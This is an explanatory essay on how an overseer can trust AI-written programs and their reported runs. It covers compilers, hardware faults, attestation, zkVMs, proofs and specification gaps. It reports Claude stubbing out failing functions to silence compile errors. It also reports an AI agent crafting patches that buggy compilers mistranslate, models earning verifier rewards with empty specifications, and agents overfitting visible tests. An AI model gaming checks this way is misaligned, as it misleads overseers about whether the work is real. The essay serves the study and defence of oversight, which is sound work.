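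Operators of large data centres have more recently found individual processors that miscalculate, although others of the same model work properly. Such a processor may get only one kind of instruction wrong, and only some of the time. Rerunning the program on a different machine will usually reveal the error, but someone first has to suspect the result.

Memory can fail too, when an electrical disturbance or a stray particle flips one of the bits (0s and 1s) that store a number. Pandas stores patient C's wait as 30.0, in a format that records a power of two separately from the remaining digits, so flipping one particular bit halves the wait to 15.0. The clinic's average then becomes 15.0 as well. Flipping other bits might change the wait by less than a billionth of a day, or turn it into an obviously absurd number.

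In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, an electronic count gave one candidate 4,096 votes too many. Officials noticed because the total was higher than was possible. A single flipped bit can add exactly 4,096 (2^12) to a number, and that remains the best explanation anyone has found. Many servers have memory that detects and corrects single flipped bits, but most laptops do not.

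### The harness

The harness is the software that launches the run and reports its result, such as the code tool in a chat assistant or the test runner in a software project. The overseer sees only what the harness passes on. Even if every component beneath it has worked, a faulty harness may report a success that never happened or omit part of the output.

AI agents that run commands often shorten long output like this:

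```text
python waits.py | tail -n 5
```

The vertical bar passes the program's output to `tail`, which prints the last five lines. In a standard Unix shell, the whole command returns `tail`'s exit status, not Python's. If `waits.py` crashes, `tail` still finishes normally, so the status is zero. Python usually writes its error message to standard error, which the bar does not pass to `tail`, so a harness that passed on only standard output and the exit status would report a clean run.

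The 67 automatic checks that passed for months without testing anything also failed at this level.

### Defects, open questions and tampering

When two environments produce different outputs, the overseer needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. The language and library documentation permits a set of outputs for a given program and input. Often this set has just one member, such as 20.0.

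A defect is a fault in a component that produces an output the program does not allow. GCC had one when it compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255, and the Pentium had one when it returned a wrong quotient. In these cases the program is not at fault, and someone has to repair or replace the component.

In other cases, such as the chemistry scripts, the set has several members because the documentation leaves the behaviour open. Python's documentation was ambiguous about the order of `glob` results until 2016 and has since described the order as system-dependent. Windows and Ubuntu therefore both behaved permissibly, and the mistake was in the scripts, which relied on an order that nobody had promised. Willoughby said that when he wrote them, the operating system had handled the sorting. An overseer should treat a case like this as an error in the program that stays hidden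 on some computers.

C leaves so much undefined that a compiler can remove a safety check without breaking the language's rules. Yang and colleagues describe how programmers cleaned up part of the source code of Google's Native Client, a sandbox for untrusted code. The new version shifted a 32-bit integer left by 32 places. C does not define the result of that shift, so the compiler was free to do anything, and it turned one of the sandbox's safety checks into an instruction that did nothing.

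Tampering differs from both because someone wants the output to be wrong, or wants the program to do something extra while the output stays right. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture why reading the source code may not reveal tampering. His argument relies on the usual practice of compiling a new version of a compiler with the previous one.

1. An attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of the attacker's own. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
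2. The attacker adds a second change: whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the compiler that comes out, and restores the original source.

The source code of both the password program and the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still adds the secret password, and it passes both changes on to every compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not write themselves, and that checking the source does not remove the problem. Defences now exist, but they involve more than reading the source.

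The clinic's manager is unlikely to face an attack like this. A more ordinary risk is that language models sometimes write programs that call for a package that sounds right but does not exist. Normally this does no harm, because the installation fails and the error exposes the mistake. But anyone can register an unused name on Python's public package index. If an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and uploads malicious code under it, the installation succeeds. The run is then clean, and the overseer loses the one sign that the model made something up. A sandbox without internet access blocks the installation, but an agent that works directly on a programmer's own computer may have no such barrier.

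If a program can alter its own checker, the trusted base also includes the program's author.

### When a model writes part of the base

People wrote most of the components described so far, but AI models have begun to write them too. One example is Bun, which runs JavaScript programs roughly as the interpreter runs Python programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at a time. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

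Sumner had at least two more copies of Claude check each piece of code for errors. Bun also already had a test suite that did not depend on the language the runtime was written in. On one version of Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner accepted the new code only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed by hand that the harness was running the tests and not skipping them.

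Earlier in the project, when told to get the code to compile, Claude had replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which removed the error messages without fixing the functions. Sumner changed the instructions, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours.

After all the tests had passed, people found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one place, the program performed a necessary step inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig carries out the step every time, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the release build that users get, which removed the step too. Debug builds worked, but the release build sometimes failed to update a web page under development. Another regression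 displayed the name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`.

Sumner says his team has fixed all 19 known regressions. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the count leaves out any regressions that nobody has noticed. But he also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes.

Since 17 June 2026, new versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, have run on the translated Bun. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. When Claude Code runs a Python script and reports the script's output, part of the harness is now code that Claude wrote.

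Comparing compilers, as Csmith does, is a useful safeguard because unrelated compilers tend to fail in different ways. Yang and colleagues never saw two of them give the same wrong output, and suspect this is because the compilers represent programs differently internally. If one model wrote several of the components that an overseer compares, those components might share a misunderstanding. Nobody has shown this for Bun, but agreement between components is weaker evidence when they have the same author.

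### How much should an overseer worry about these components?

She has little reason to worry about Python or pandas when a short program uses common operations. Millions of people use both, and a fault in averaging three numbers would soon be found. By contrast, the assistant has just written the clinic's program, and it has run only once.

Of the about 188 real failures that Chen and colleagues examined, none came from the interpreter or anything beneath it. The true share of failures from those layers could still be as high as 1.6%, but it is clearly small compared with the share from errors in the program.

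An invented example illustrates what this means for an overseer's time. Suppose a program is wrong one time in 10, and the components beneath it spoil one run in 10,000. The chance that something has gone wrong is then about 10.01%. Perfect components would reduce it to 10%, while halving the program error rate would reduce it to about 5%.

Hardware faults are a greater concern in very large calculations, because every hour of computing is another chance for one to occur. If a machine made one silent error in every 100 million hours, a one-second script would have about 3 chances in a trillion of encountering one. A calculation that kept 10,000 machines busy for 1,000 hours would have a chance of nearly 10%. Unusual hardware, a newly released library or a recently translated runtime also deserves more suspicion, because fewer people have had time to find its faults.

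A fault in a shared component also affects more people than a mistake in one program. If the assistant misreads the manager's question, one clinic gets a wrong average. The chemistry scripts, however, may have affected more than a hundred papers, whose authors had no reason to compare operating systems.

These odds cover only accidental faults. An attacker who registers a hallucinated package name will choose one that models generate often, so the rarity of accidental faults doesn't indicate the risk of an attack.

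## How far can the required trust be reduced?

When a clinic computes an average, accidental faults in these components are too rare to justify much effort. Someone who pays money based on a result reported by a stranger's computer, or who compiles software for a nuclear power station, has more reason to worry. Several techniques remove components from the trusted computing base, though each also adds something new to it.

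### Running the program on a different stack

The simplest technique is to run the same program on the same input with a different stack (interpreter, libraries, operating system and hardware) and compare the outputs. The manager could send her file and the five lines to a colleague whose laptop has a different operating system and make of processor. If that laptop also prints 20.0, she no longer has to trust either machine's operating system or processor on its own, because the number could be wrong only if two unrelated faults had produced the same error. Chemists who had run the 2014 scripts on both Windows 10 and Ubuntu 16 would have seen two different chemical shifts.

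How much the second run helps depends on what the two stacks share. Suppose again that faults beneath the program spoil one run in 10,000. Two stacks with nothing in common would both go wrong in about one pair of runs in 100 million, and even then their wrong answers would rarely match. But the colleague's laptop probably has the same version of pandas, so pandas stays in the trusted base. The manager could avoid pandas by repeating the calculation in a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet would be a new program, which may have its own mistakes.

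She also needs a rule for how close the outputs must be. Computers round decimal fractions, so two correct stacks that add the same long column of numbers in different orders may differ in the last digits. A larger difference shows that something is wrong, but not on which machine. As with any rerun, agreement between the outputs doesn't show that the program itself is correct.

### Rebuilding the tools from source

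Most software arrives as a binary, a file of processor instructions that a compiler produced from source code. Someone who reads the source code of the Python interpreter must still trust whoever compiled it. Reproducible builds remove that person from the trusted base. The developers arrange the build so that the same source, compiler and settings always give the same binary, bit for bit. Several people then build it independently and compare their hashes with the hash of the official copy. If an intruder had added something to the official copy, its hash would differ.

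Most of the work of making builds match is removing accidental differences. Many builds write the current date or a folder name into the binary, or process files in whatever order the operating system lists them. But because all the builders use the same compiler, if it has a fault or contains Thompson's secret password, they all get the same bad binary with matching hashes.

Diverse double-compiling, described in Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), addresses Thompson's attack by testing a suspect compiler, A, with a second compiler, T, from unrelated developers.

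1. Compile A's source code with T. Call the result A1. Its bytes differ from those of the installed A, because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave as A's source prescribes.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with A1. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2, bit for bit, with the installed A, which should itself be the result of A compiling its own source.

If no one has tampered with the installed A, it and A2 both come from compilers that follow the same source, so the two files match. If A has been adding a secret password to every compiler it compiles, the files differ because only the installed copy contains the addition. An attacker could avoid detection only by putting the same addition into T or by tampering with the tools that do the comparison. T can be slow and old-fashioned, as long as it translates A's source correctly.

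The test works only if A always gives the same output for the same input, as in a reproducible build. A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source. If the source contains a mistake, such as a rule that mistranslates a comparison, both files will contain it and still match.

### A compiler with a proof

Ruling out honest mistakes as well requires a proof that the compiler translates correctly. CompCert, the C compiler that held up well against Csmith, has such a proof. According to the theorem on CompCert's website, if the compiler translates a source program without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the compiled code is one that the source program allows, or an improvement on one. Observable behaviour means, roughly, what the program reads and writes and whether it finishes. A source program can allow several behaviours because the C language leaves some choices to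 the compiler. "Improvement" covers programs that perform an operation the language leaves undefined, for which the theorem guarantees very little.

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes the use of the CompCert compiler in a control system for nuclear plants. The proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, rechecks CompCert's proof every time someone builds the compiler from source. The plant software avoids the compiler features that the proof does not cover.

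The proof removes the compiler's main translation stages from the trusted base and adds Coq. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) report in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that Coq has had about one critical bug a year on average. But they think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally hit such a bug, not notice it, and accept a false theorem as a result.

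Several other things still need trust, because the theorem starts after CompCert has parsed the source text and stops before other tools assemble and link the result:

- the code that turns the text of a C program into CompCert's internal form;
- the code that writes out the final instructions, and the assembler and linker that process them;
- the C standard library, which another compiler has usually compiled;
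- the tools that turned CompCert itself into a program that runs;
- the mathematical descriptions of the C language and of the processor.

Monniaux and Boulmé found that none of CompCert's known problems were in the verified parts. Most were in the code that writes out the final instructions, where it is easy to put operands in the wrong order. One error was in the processor description used by a version of CompCert for a specialised chip. In that description, a certain kind of memory read always returned 0, but on the real chip it could return something else. Coq accepted the proofs because they were valid for the processor as described. Someone later corrected the description.

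Monniaux and Boulmé also point out that CompCert, oddly, trusts a processor's division instruction if there is one, but its developers must prove the result correct if CompCert builds division out of simpler instructions. A verified compiler would therefore not have prevented the Pentium's wrong quotients.

The clinic's manager would gain little from CompCert. If someone compiled her Python interpreter with it, its correctness theorem would cover the translation of the interpreter from C, but not whether the interpreter implements Python correctly or pandas adds correctly.

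### Signed reports from the processor

An overseer can use these techniques only if she controls the software on the machine. When a program runs on a cloud company's servers, she has to take the company's word for which program ran.

Hardware attestation replaces the company's word with a signature from the processor. Some processors can set up a trusted execution environment, a part of memory that they keep encrypted so the server's owner cannot read it. When a program starts there, the processor records the program's hash in a report and signs the report with a secret key that the chip's maker vouches for. The overseer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program she expected. The program can also put a hash of its output into a report, which ties the output to the run.

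Attestation is supposed to remove the need to trust the cloud company, its staff and the server's main operating system, but it adds the need to trust the chip's design, its built-in software and the chip maker's keys. Users also still have to trust everything inside the protected environment, including the interpreter and the libraries, because a hash of pandas identifies the copy but doesn't show that it works.

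Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that an attack called TEE.fail defeated the latest versions from three chipmakers. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed *DDRop*, a small device that attaches to a server's memory and makes the processor use out-of-date data. On Intel's system, they used it to forge the attestation report. The device costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise to prevent attacks requiring physical access. That is a fair description of the product, but the overseer wanted to stop trusting the server's owner, who has physical access.

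Some attacks don't require physical access. In April 2026, researchers disclosed another flaw, which let a malicious cloud company forge reports on AMD's system using software alone (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD has acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates.

### Proofs that a program ran

A cryptographic proof of execution is meant to remove the need to trust the machine that ran the program. The usual tool is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, which runs a program and produces a short proof that the program gives the stated output. "Zero-knowledge" refers to the option of keeping some of the data secret. The prover runs the program, and the verifier checks the proof. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and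 colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four steps.

1. The zkVM runs the compiled program one instruction at a time and records every intermediate value in a table.
2. It encodes the table in a system of equations that should hold only if each step follows the rules of the processor. For an addition, one equation requires the recorded result to equal the sum of the two recorded inputs, with the usual wraparound for numbers too large for 32 bits.
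3. It produces a short proof that all the equations hold.
4. The verifier checks the proof in milliseconds, even if the calculation took hours, and does not repeat the calculation.

If the system works as intended, no prover can in practice get a wrong output accepted. The trusted base no longer includes the prover's staff, operating system or hardware, because a miscalculation during the run would break one of the equations. It now includes the equations themselves, the verifier's software and some assumptions about cryptography. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the run itself, so people mostly use zkVMs where strangers deal with each other directly, as on blockchains.

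A zkVM has hundreds of thousands of equations. If one is missing, ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it, because honest provers still get the right outputs and valid proofs. The gap helps only a dishonest prover, who fills in the table with values the processor would never produce. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-52484* (June 2025) describes such a flaw in a zkVM called RISC Zero. A missing equation let a dishonest prover make many common instructions work on the wrong number. Christoph Hochrainer reported the flaw, and the maker rated it critical.

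There have been other such cases. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six zkVMs and found 11 bugs in three of them, including one in RISC Zero that earlier audits had missed. Wen and colleagues later found 14 more bugs, all since patched, in six leading zkVMs. Related systems have had such flaws too. In September 2026, a bug in the proof system used by the payment service Payy allowed a forged withdrawal that cost Payy about $1.9 million, although Payy had described its own calculation correctly.

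That loss is an example in Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson's *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), which is mainly about the compiler. A zkVM proves that a binary ran correctly, but people review the source code. If the compiler mistranslates the source, the proof is still valid, but the program it covers behaves differently from the source. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known mistranslation bugs that affect Rust, the language of most zkVM programs, and tried them on two zkVMs. On one, SP1, 48 of the bugs led to a wrong output, for which the zkVM would still have produced a valid proof.

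Accidents of this kind seem to be rare. Thirteen existing programs were built with and without the bugs that worked on SP1. In 447 of the 552 combinations that built, the bug did not change the binary. In the other 105, the two versions had the same code or behaved the same on every input tried.

Attacks are a greater concern. Tan and colleagues had an AI agent write patches that looked like routine improvements and were correct as source code, but that a buggy compiler would mistranslate. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at a cost of about $40 per project. Of its 12 successful patches, four led to a wrong output and eight made the program fail on a valid input. One patch was for a program that edits signed photographs. When built with the compiler from an official version of SP1, the patched program could return the original photo to a user who asked for it to be darkened, with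 a valid proof that it was the darkened version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the patch, because the source code was correct. Reproducible builds would not have helped, because rebuilding the program with the same compiler would have produced the same faulty binary.

### Checking the answer instead of the run

Even if someone fixed all these flaws and gave the manager a perfect certificate of execution, it would prove that run(P, x, E) = y, but not that P was the right program.

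A certifying algorithm supplies evidence about the answer instead. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines it as an algorithm that returns a witness with each output, which is a piece of data that makes it easy to confirm that the output is correct for that input. A small program called a checker uses the witness to confirm this.

Suppose a program claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, the largest whole number that divides both, is 6. As its witness it returns −1 and 3, because

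```text
84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6
```

The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers, since 84 = 14 × 6 and 30 = 5 × 6. It also confirms the equation 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 84 × (−1) and 30 × 3, and therefore their sum, which is 6. No number larger than 6 divides 6, so 84 and 30 have no larger common divisor.

Both checks are necessary. If the program had returned 12, it could have supplied the true equation 84 × (−2) + 30 × 6 = 12, but 12 does not divide 30. If it had returned 3, the division check would have passed, but no whole numbers could complete the equation, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

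In Python, the checker for two positive whole numbers is very short:

```python
def check(a, b, g, x, y):
    return g > 0 and a % g == 0 and b % g == 0 and a*x + b*y == g
```

Here `a % g` is the remainder when `a` is divided by `g`. A program would normally find the witness by extending Euclid's method, which divides repeatedly: 84 is 2 × 30 + 24, then 30 is 1 × 24 + 6, and 24 is exactly 4 × 6. The last remainder before zero is 6, and working backwards gives 6 = 30 − 24 = 30 − (84 − 2 × 30) = 3 × 30 − 84. The overseer does not need to know how the witness was found, and it would be just as good if a language model had guessed it.

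The overseer therefore no longer has to trust the program that found 6, or the interpreter, compiler and processor that ran it. She does have to trust the checker, whatever runs the checker, and the short argument for why the witness is enough. In this example, she can check the witness by hand instead of using a program. She must supply 84 and 30 herself, however, because a program that misread the input could return a valid witness for the wrong pair of numbers.

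The approach is most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. McConnell and colleagues describe a case from LEDA, a software library for problems about networks. One of its programs checks whether a network of points and lines can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program used a well-known method that had been proven correct. In 1993, a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The developers took several days to find the mistake in their code.

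They then changed the program so that it had to give evidence for either answer. If a drawing without crossings exists, the program returns a description of one. If not, it returns a part of the network that contains one of two small patterns, neither of which can be drawn without a crossing. The first version was much slower than the old program on large networks, and a fast one took some time to develop.

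The checker can have mistakes too, but it is usually far simpler than the program it checks, so formally proving it correct is more practical. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) proved checkers correct for several typical LEDA problems.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has found a suitable witness. Both a witness and a formal proof that a program meets its specification also need an exact statement to prove. "The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30" is exact, but "the average wait of patients referred in March" can be read in two ways. If it means the mean of the recorded waits, 20 is correct, and a checker can confirm that 10 + 20 + 30 = 3 × 20. If it also includes patient D's 60 days, 30 is correct, and a checker can confirm that 10 + 20 + 30 + 60 = 4 × 30.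 The manager would still have to decide which average she meant.

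## What must an overseer know that no run can show?

The manager has to settle several things without help from the run, including which average she meant. To rely on 20.0, she needs to know that the program answers her question, that its model of the clinic represents waiting in a way that suits the question, and that the file records what happened to the patients. "Model" here means a simplified description of the clinic, not the language model behind the assistant. The question, the model and the data can each be wrong on the clinic's table even when the run is clean.

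### Five clean runs

Suppose the assistant had confused patients referred in March with patients seen in March. If the program reads the `seen` column as dates too, its third line could be:

```python
march = table[table["seen"].dt.month == 3]
```

This keeps A, B and E, and drops C, whose appointment was in April. The average of 10, 20 and 20 is 16.7, which is a correct answer to a different question from the one the manager asked.

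The model can be wrong even when the program selects the right patients. Someone who thinks that people still waiting belong in the average has to give patient D a number:

```python
average = march["wait_days"].fillna(60).mean()
```

`fillna` replaces blanks. Here it fills D's blank with the 60 days D has waited so far, and the program prints 30.0. The eventual average will be at least that, because D's full wait will be at least 60 days. With `fillna(0)`, the program prints 15.0, the same as the earlier program that counted D's blank cell as zero days.

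Finally, a clerk may have typed C's wait as 3 instead of 30. The original program would then print 11.0. A program that checked the wait against the dates could catch this, because C's row gives a referral on 20 March and an appointment on 19 April, which are 30 days apart. But if the clerk had also typed the appointment as 23 March, the row would be consistent, and only something outside the file, such as the appointment book or patient C, could show that it was wrong.

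| What the program or file does | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original program and file | (10 + 20 + 30) / 3 | 20.0 |
| Selects patients seen in March | (10 + 20 + 20) / 3 | 16.7 |
| Counts D at 60 days so far | (10 + 20 + 30 + 60) / 4 | 30.0 |
| Counts D at zero days | (10 + 20 + 30 + 0) / 4 | 15.0 |
| Has C's wait mistyped as 3 | (10 + 20 + 3) / 3 | 11.0 |

All five runs end with an exit status of zero and no warnings.

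### The interpreter never receives the intention

In the equation run(P, x, E) = y, the interpreter works only from P, x and E. These don't include what the manager wants to know, so a run can't show it.

Suppose two managers have the same file and type the same question. One is writing a report on completed appointments, so she wants the average of the recorded waits. The other is worried that patients are waiting too long, so she wants D to count. The assistant gives both of them the same five lines, and their logs, hashes, library versions and outputs match, yet 20.0 is right for the first manager and wrong for the second. Nobody can tell from these records whether 20.0 is the right answer. A longer record or a certificate of execution wouldn't help, because it would still be about P, x, E and y.

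The intention does partly get into the program, because the assistant read the question before writing it. The program text is therefore useful evidence of how the assistant understood the question, and a manager who reads the third line can see that it selects by referral date. But she learns this by reading the program and comparing it with what she wants, which she could do without running it. Pasting the question into the program as a comment would add nothing, because Python ignores comments. Asking another language model to compare the program with the question is a real check, but that model also sees only the question's wording, which was the same for both managers, so it can't tell what each of them wanted.

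*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in terms of sets. A program is correct if it belongs to U, the set of all programs that would satisfy the user. No computer can test this directly, because only the user knows what she wants, and in the paper's setting she can't read programs. So she describes what she wants in words, and someone turns the words into a formal specification. If her description is good, the set of programs that meet the specification contains everything in U, but it usually contains other programs too, because people leave out details.

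Councilman and colleagues give an example from Ansible, a language for administering computers remotely. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the remote computer, from the administrator's computer to the remote one, or from the remote computer to the administrator's. They meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote only programs that copied from the administrator's computer. An overseer who took the models' agreement as a sign that they had understood the request would have been wrong.

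### An older dispute about proof

Computer scientists argued about this long before language models could write programs. In the 1970s, many hoped that programmers would one day prove their programs correct instead of just testing them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked this hope in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Most of their paper is about how people come to believe a theorem. Mathematicians read a proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in other work, and they find mistakes along the way. The paper argues that nobody would do this with the verification of a program, which is long, shallow and dull.

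They also had a logical objection, which they thought too obvious to be controversial. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He now knows that the program is formally correct, but not how reliable or safe it is, within what limits it will work, or what it will do outside them.

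They also object that showing a program agrees with its specification is worth something only if people arrived at the two separately. In real projects, programmers who find a mismatch change one to match the other, so each gradually loses its value as a check on the other. This objection applies with some force to an assistant that writes a program and then writes tests for it. If it interprets the manager's request as meaning patients seen in March, it will write both the program and the tests to select those patients, and every test will pass even if the manager meant something else.

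Parts of the paper have aged badly. De Millo and colleagues predicted that no verifier would ever output "VERIFIED" for a real program of any size. CompCert, with its machine-checked proof, is good evidence against that, and the proof is useful even if nobody reads it. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that the paper still draws the complaint in his title, from a colleague of an editor who was including it in a collection of classic papers. But the point about the informal step holds however good verifiers become, because someone would still have to give even a perfect verifier the specification.

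*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a conference on accidental nuclear war, opens with a near miss. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The radar had detected the rising moon. The designers had worked from a simplified description of what might appear in the sky, which did not include the moon.

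Smith thinks a proof of correctness would not have helped. In his account, the designers' model sits between the program and the world. The specification and the program are both written in terms of that model, so a proof that they agree can't show whether the model fits the world. If the model omits the moon, the specification will omit it too. Simulations have the same limitation, because people build them from the same model. Smith adds that nobody has a general theory of how models relate to the world, and he suggests that computer scientists describe their proofs as showing "relative consistency" rather than "correctness".

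The moon incident was a failure of the model, but Smith's paper also describes a failure of data. An operator mounted a training tape that simulated a full-scale Soviet attack on a backup computer. The main computer then happened to develop a problem, and the backup went into service. For some tense moments, people mistook the simulation for a real attack.

Smith's example of answering the wrong question is a program for factoring whole numbers. Its specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof was valid, because 1 × 14 = 14. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification. Each repair excludes an answer that somebody has thought of. People who write contracts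 have the same problem, but they can rely on common sense to fill the gaps. Smith notes that nobody who orders a refrigerator specifies that it should not fling things across the room when the door opens.

He also asks whose intention counts. The people want peace, the president thinks this requires a strong defence, and after several more steps a technician has to write a program to distinguish a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program can do exactly what the technician intended and still not do what anyone earlier in the chain wanted. The clinic's manager may also be in the middle of such a chain, if she is asking on behalf of a health authority that has its own definition of a wait.

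Proofs are still useful, and Smith doesn't claim otherwise. Trying to prove something about a program forces people to write down their assumptions, which exposes many mistakes.

The philosopher James Fetzer reopened the dispute in 1988 with a different objection, in "Program Verification: The Very Idea". He argued that a proof is about an abstract machine, but a running program is a physical process, and no proof can guarantee that a physical machine will behave as described. The article angered many specialists, and ten of them signed a letter to the journal complaining that Fetzer had misrepresented both the practice and the goals of their field.

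For an overseer, both sides can be right. Fetzer described a real gap between the program text and the output, where the trusted computing base is, and engineers can narrow it with better hardware or a second machine. De Millo and colleagues, like Smith, worried about the gap between the program text and what somebody wanted the program for, which replacing the processor does not narrow.

### When the output looks absurd

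One natural reply is that a wrong program often produces obviously wrong output. If the clinic's program had printed −4 or 9,000, the manager would have known at once from the run that something was wrong.

Outputs expose many wrong programs, but to recognize these outputs as wrong, she would have needed to know already that a wait can't be negative and that nobody has been waiting for 25 years. The people who assessed the warning at Thule also relied on knowledge that was not in the radar program. According to Smith, they decided against it partly because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

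Expectations also help only when the wrong answer is surprising. The five averages in the table range from 11 to 30 days, and a manager could believe any of them.

In software testing, an oracle is a way to decide whether an output is right, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. The problem is worst for the programs people most want to write, since someone who already knew the answer would seldom need the program. The easiest oracle to use is whether the program crashes, and it is the only one a clean run has passed. Hardly any program is supposed to crash, so testers can feed a program millions of random inputs and collect the crashes without knowing what it is for.

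Between a crash and a full answer key there are partial oracles, which are properties that a right answer should have. An average can't be lower than the shortest wait or higher than the longest:

```python
waits = march["wait_days"]
assert waits.min() <= average <= waits.max()
```

The second line stops the program with an error if the condition is false. This check would catch a program that added the waits without dividing, but all five runs in the table pass it.

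Another kind of partial oracle compares two runs. If someone doubles every wait in the file, the average should double too. Testers call this metamorphic testing, and it is useful because nobody has to know the right average for either file. Of the clinic's programs, the one that counts D at zero days passes, since its output goes from 15 to 30. The one that counts D at 60 days fails, because the 60 is written in the program, not the file, so doubling the waits in the file gives (20 + 40 + 60 + 60) / 4, or 45, instead of 60. For the manager, who is worried about long waits, the test rejects the program closest to what she wants and accepts one of the worst. It does so because the doubling rule assumes that every wait that counts, including D's, is in the `wait_days` column.

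### Tests and proofs

A better reply is that an overseer can ask for tests, or even a formal proof, instead of relying on a bare run. Both compare the program with a specification. A test specifies the right output for one input, while a proof can cover every input. But the overseer still has to know whether the specification is right. One could prove that the clinic's original program returns the mean of the non-blank waits in rows with a March referral. That proof would be valid, but it wouldn't help the manager who wants D to count.

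A specification can also be so weak that almost anything meets it. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer writes conditions on a function's input after `requires` and conditions on its output after `ensures`, and a verifier tries to prove that the output conditions hold whenever the input conditions do. `ensures true` holds for any output, and `requires false` rules out every input, so a verifier will accept almost any program with either one.

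This has become a practical problem for people who train language models on verified code. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for these empty ones. Otherwise a model could score more with an empty specification that verifies than with a serious attempt that doesn't, and might learn to write only empty ones. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), models earned rewards for writing programs that a verifier accepted. On some tasks the specification left out the point of the task, so a trivial program was enough. On others, the prompt included a helper function that already did the work, and the model just called it. The verifier was correct to accept these programs, because they met their specifications.

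Tests have the same weakness, since they cover only the cases that someone wrote down. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. Strong and weak models all scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse than the stronger ones on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for more capable models, so part of this problem may fade as models improve, but even the strongest models had a gap. An overseer who saw only the visible test results could not have told a good program from one fitted to those tests.

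*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) separates three requirements for any automatic check. The check must run properly, its conditions for accepting an answer must capture the task, and the program it is checking must not be able to tamper with it. A run can provide evidence about the first requirement, but only someone who knows the task can judge the second. In one study the survey describes, models had to work out a general rule from examples, and a check based on those examples also rewarded models that merely listed cases. Because the researchers knew they wanted a rule, they could expose the shortcut by restating each task in a logically equivalent form and checking whether the answer still held.

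Councilman and colleagues measured how far a good specification can take an overseer, using their own verifier, Astrogator. They wrote 21 Ansible tasks, such as creating a directory or installing a program. For each task, they wrote a specification by hand in a restricted form of English that a user should be able to read, and had six language models write ten programs. They ran the programs on test machines to see which were correct, and separately gave them to the verifier.

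| | Correct on the test machines | Wrong on the test machines |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted | 277 | 70 |
| Verifier rejected | 57 | 856 |

Only 26.5% of the 1,260 programs were correct, compared with 79.8% of those the verifier accepted. The 26.5% is of little interest today because the language models were mostly small and are now old. The 70 wrong programs that the verifier accepted are more informative because they met specifications that experts had written carefully.

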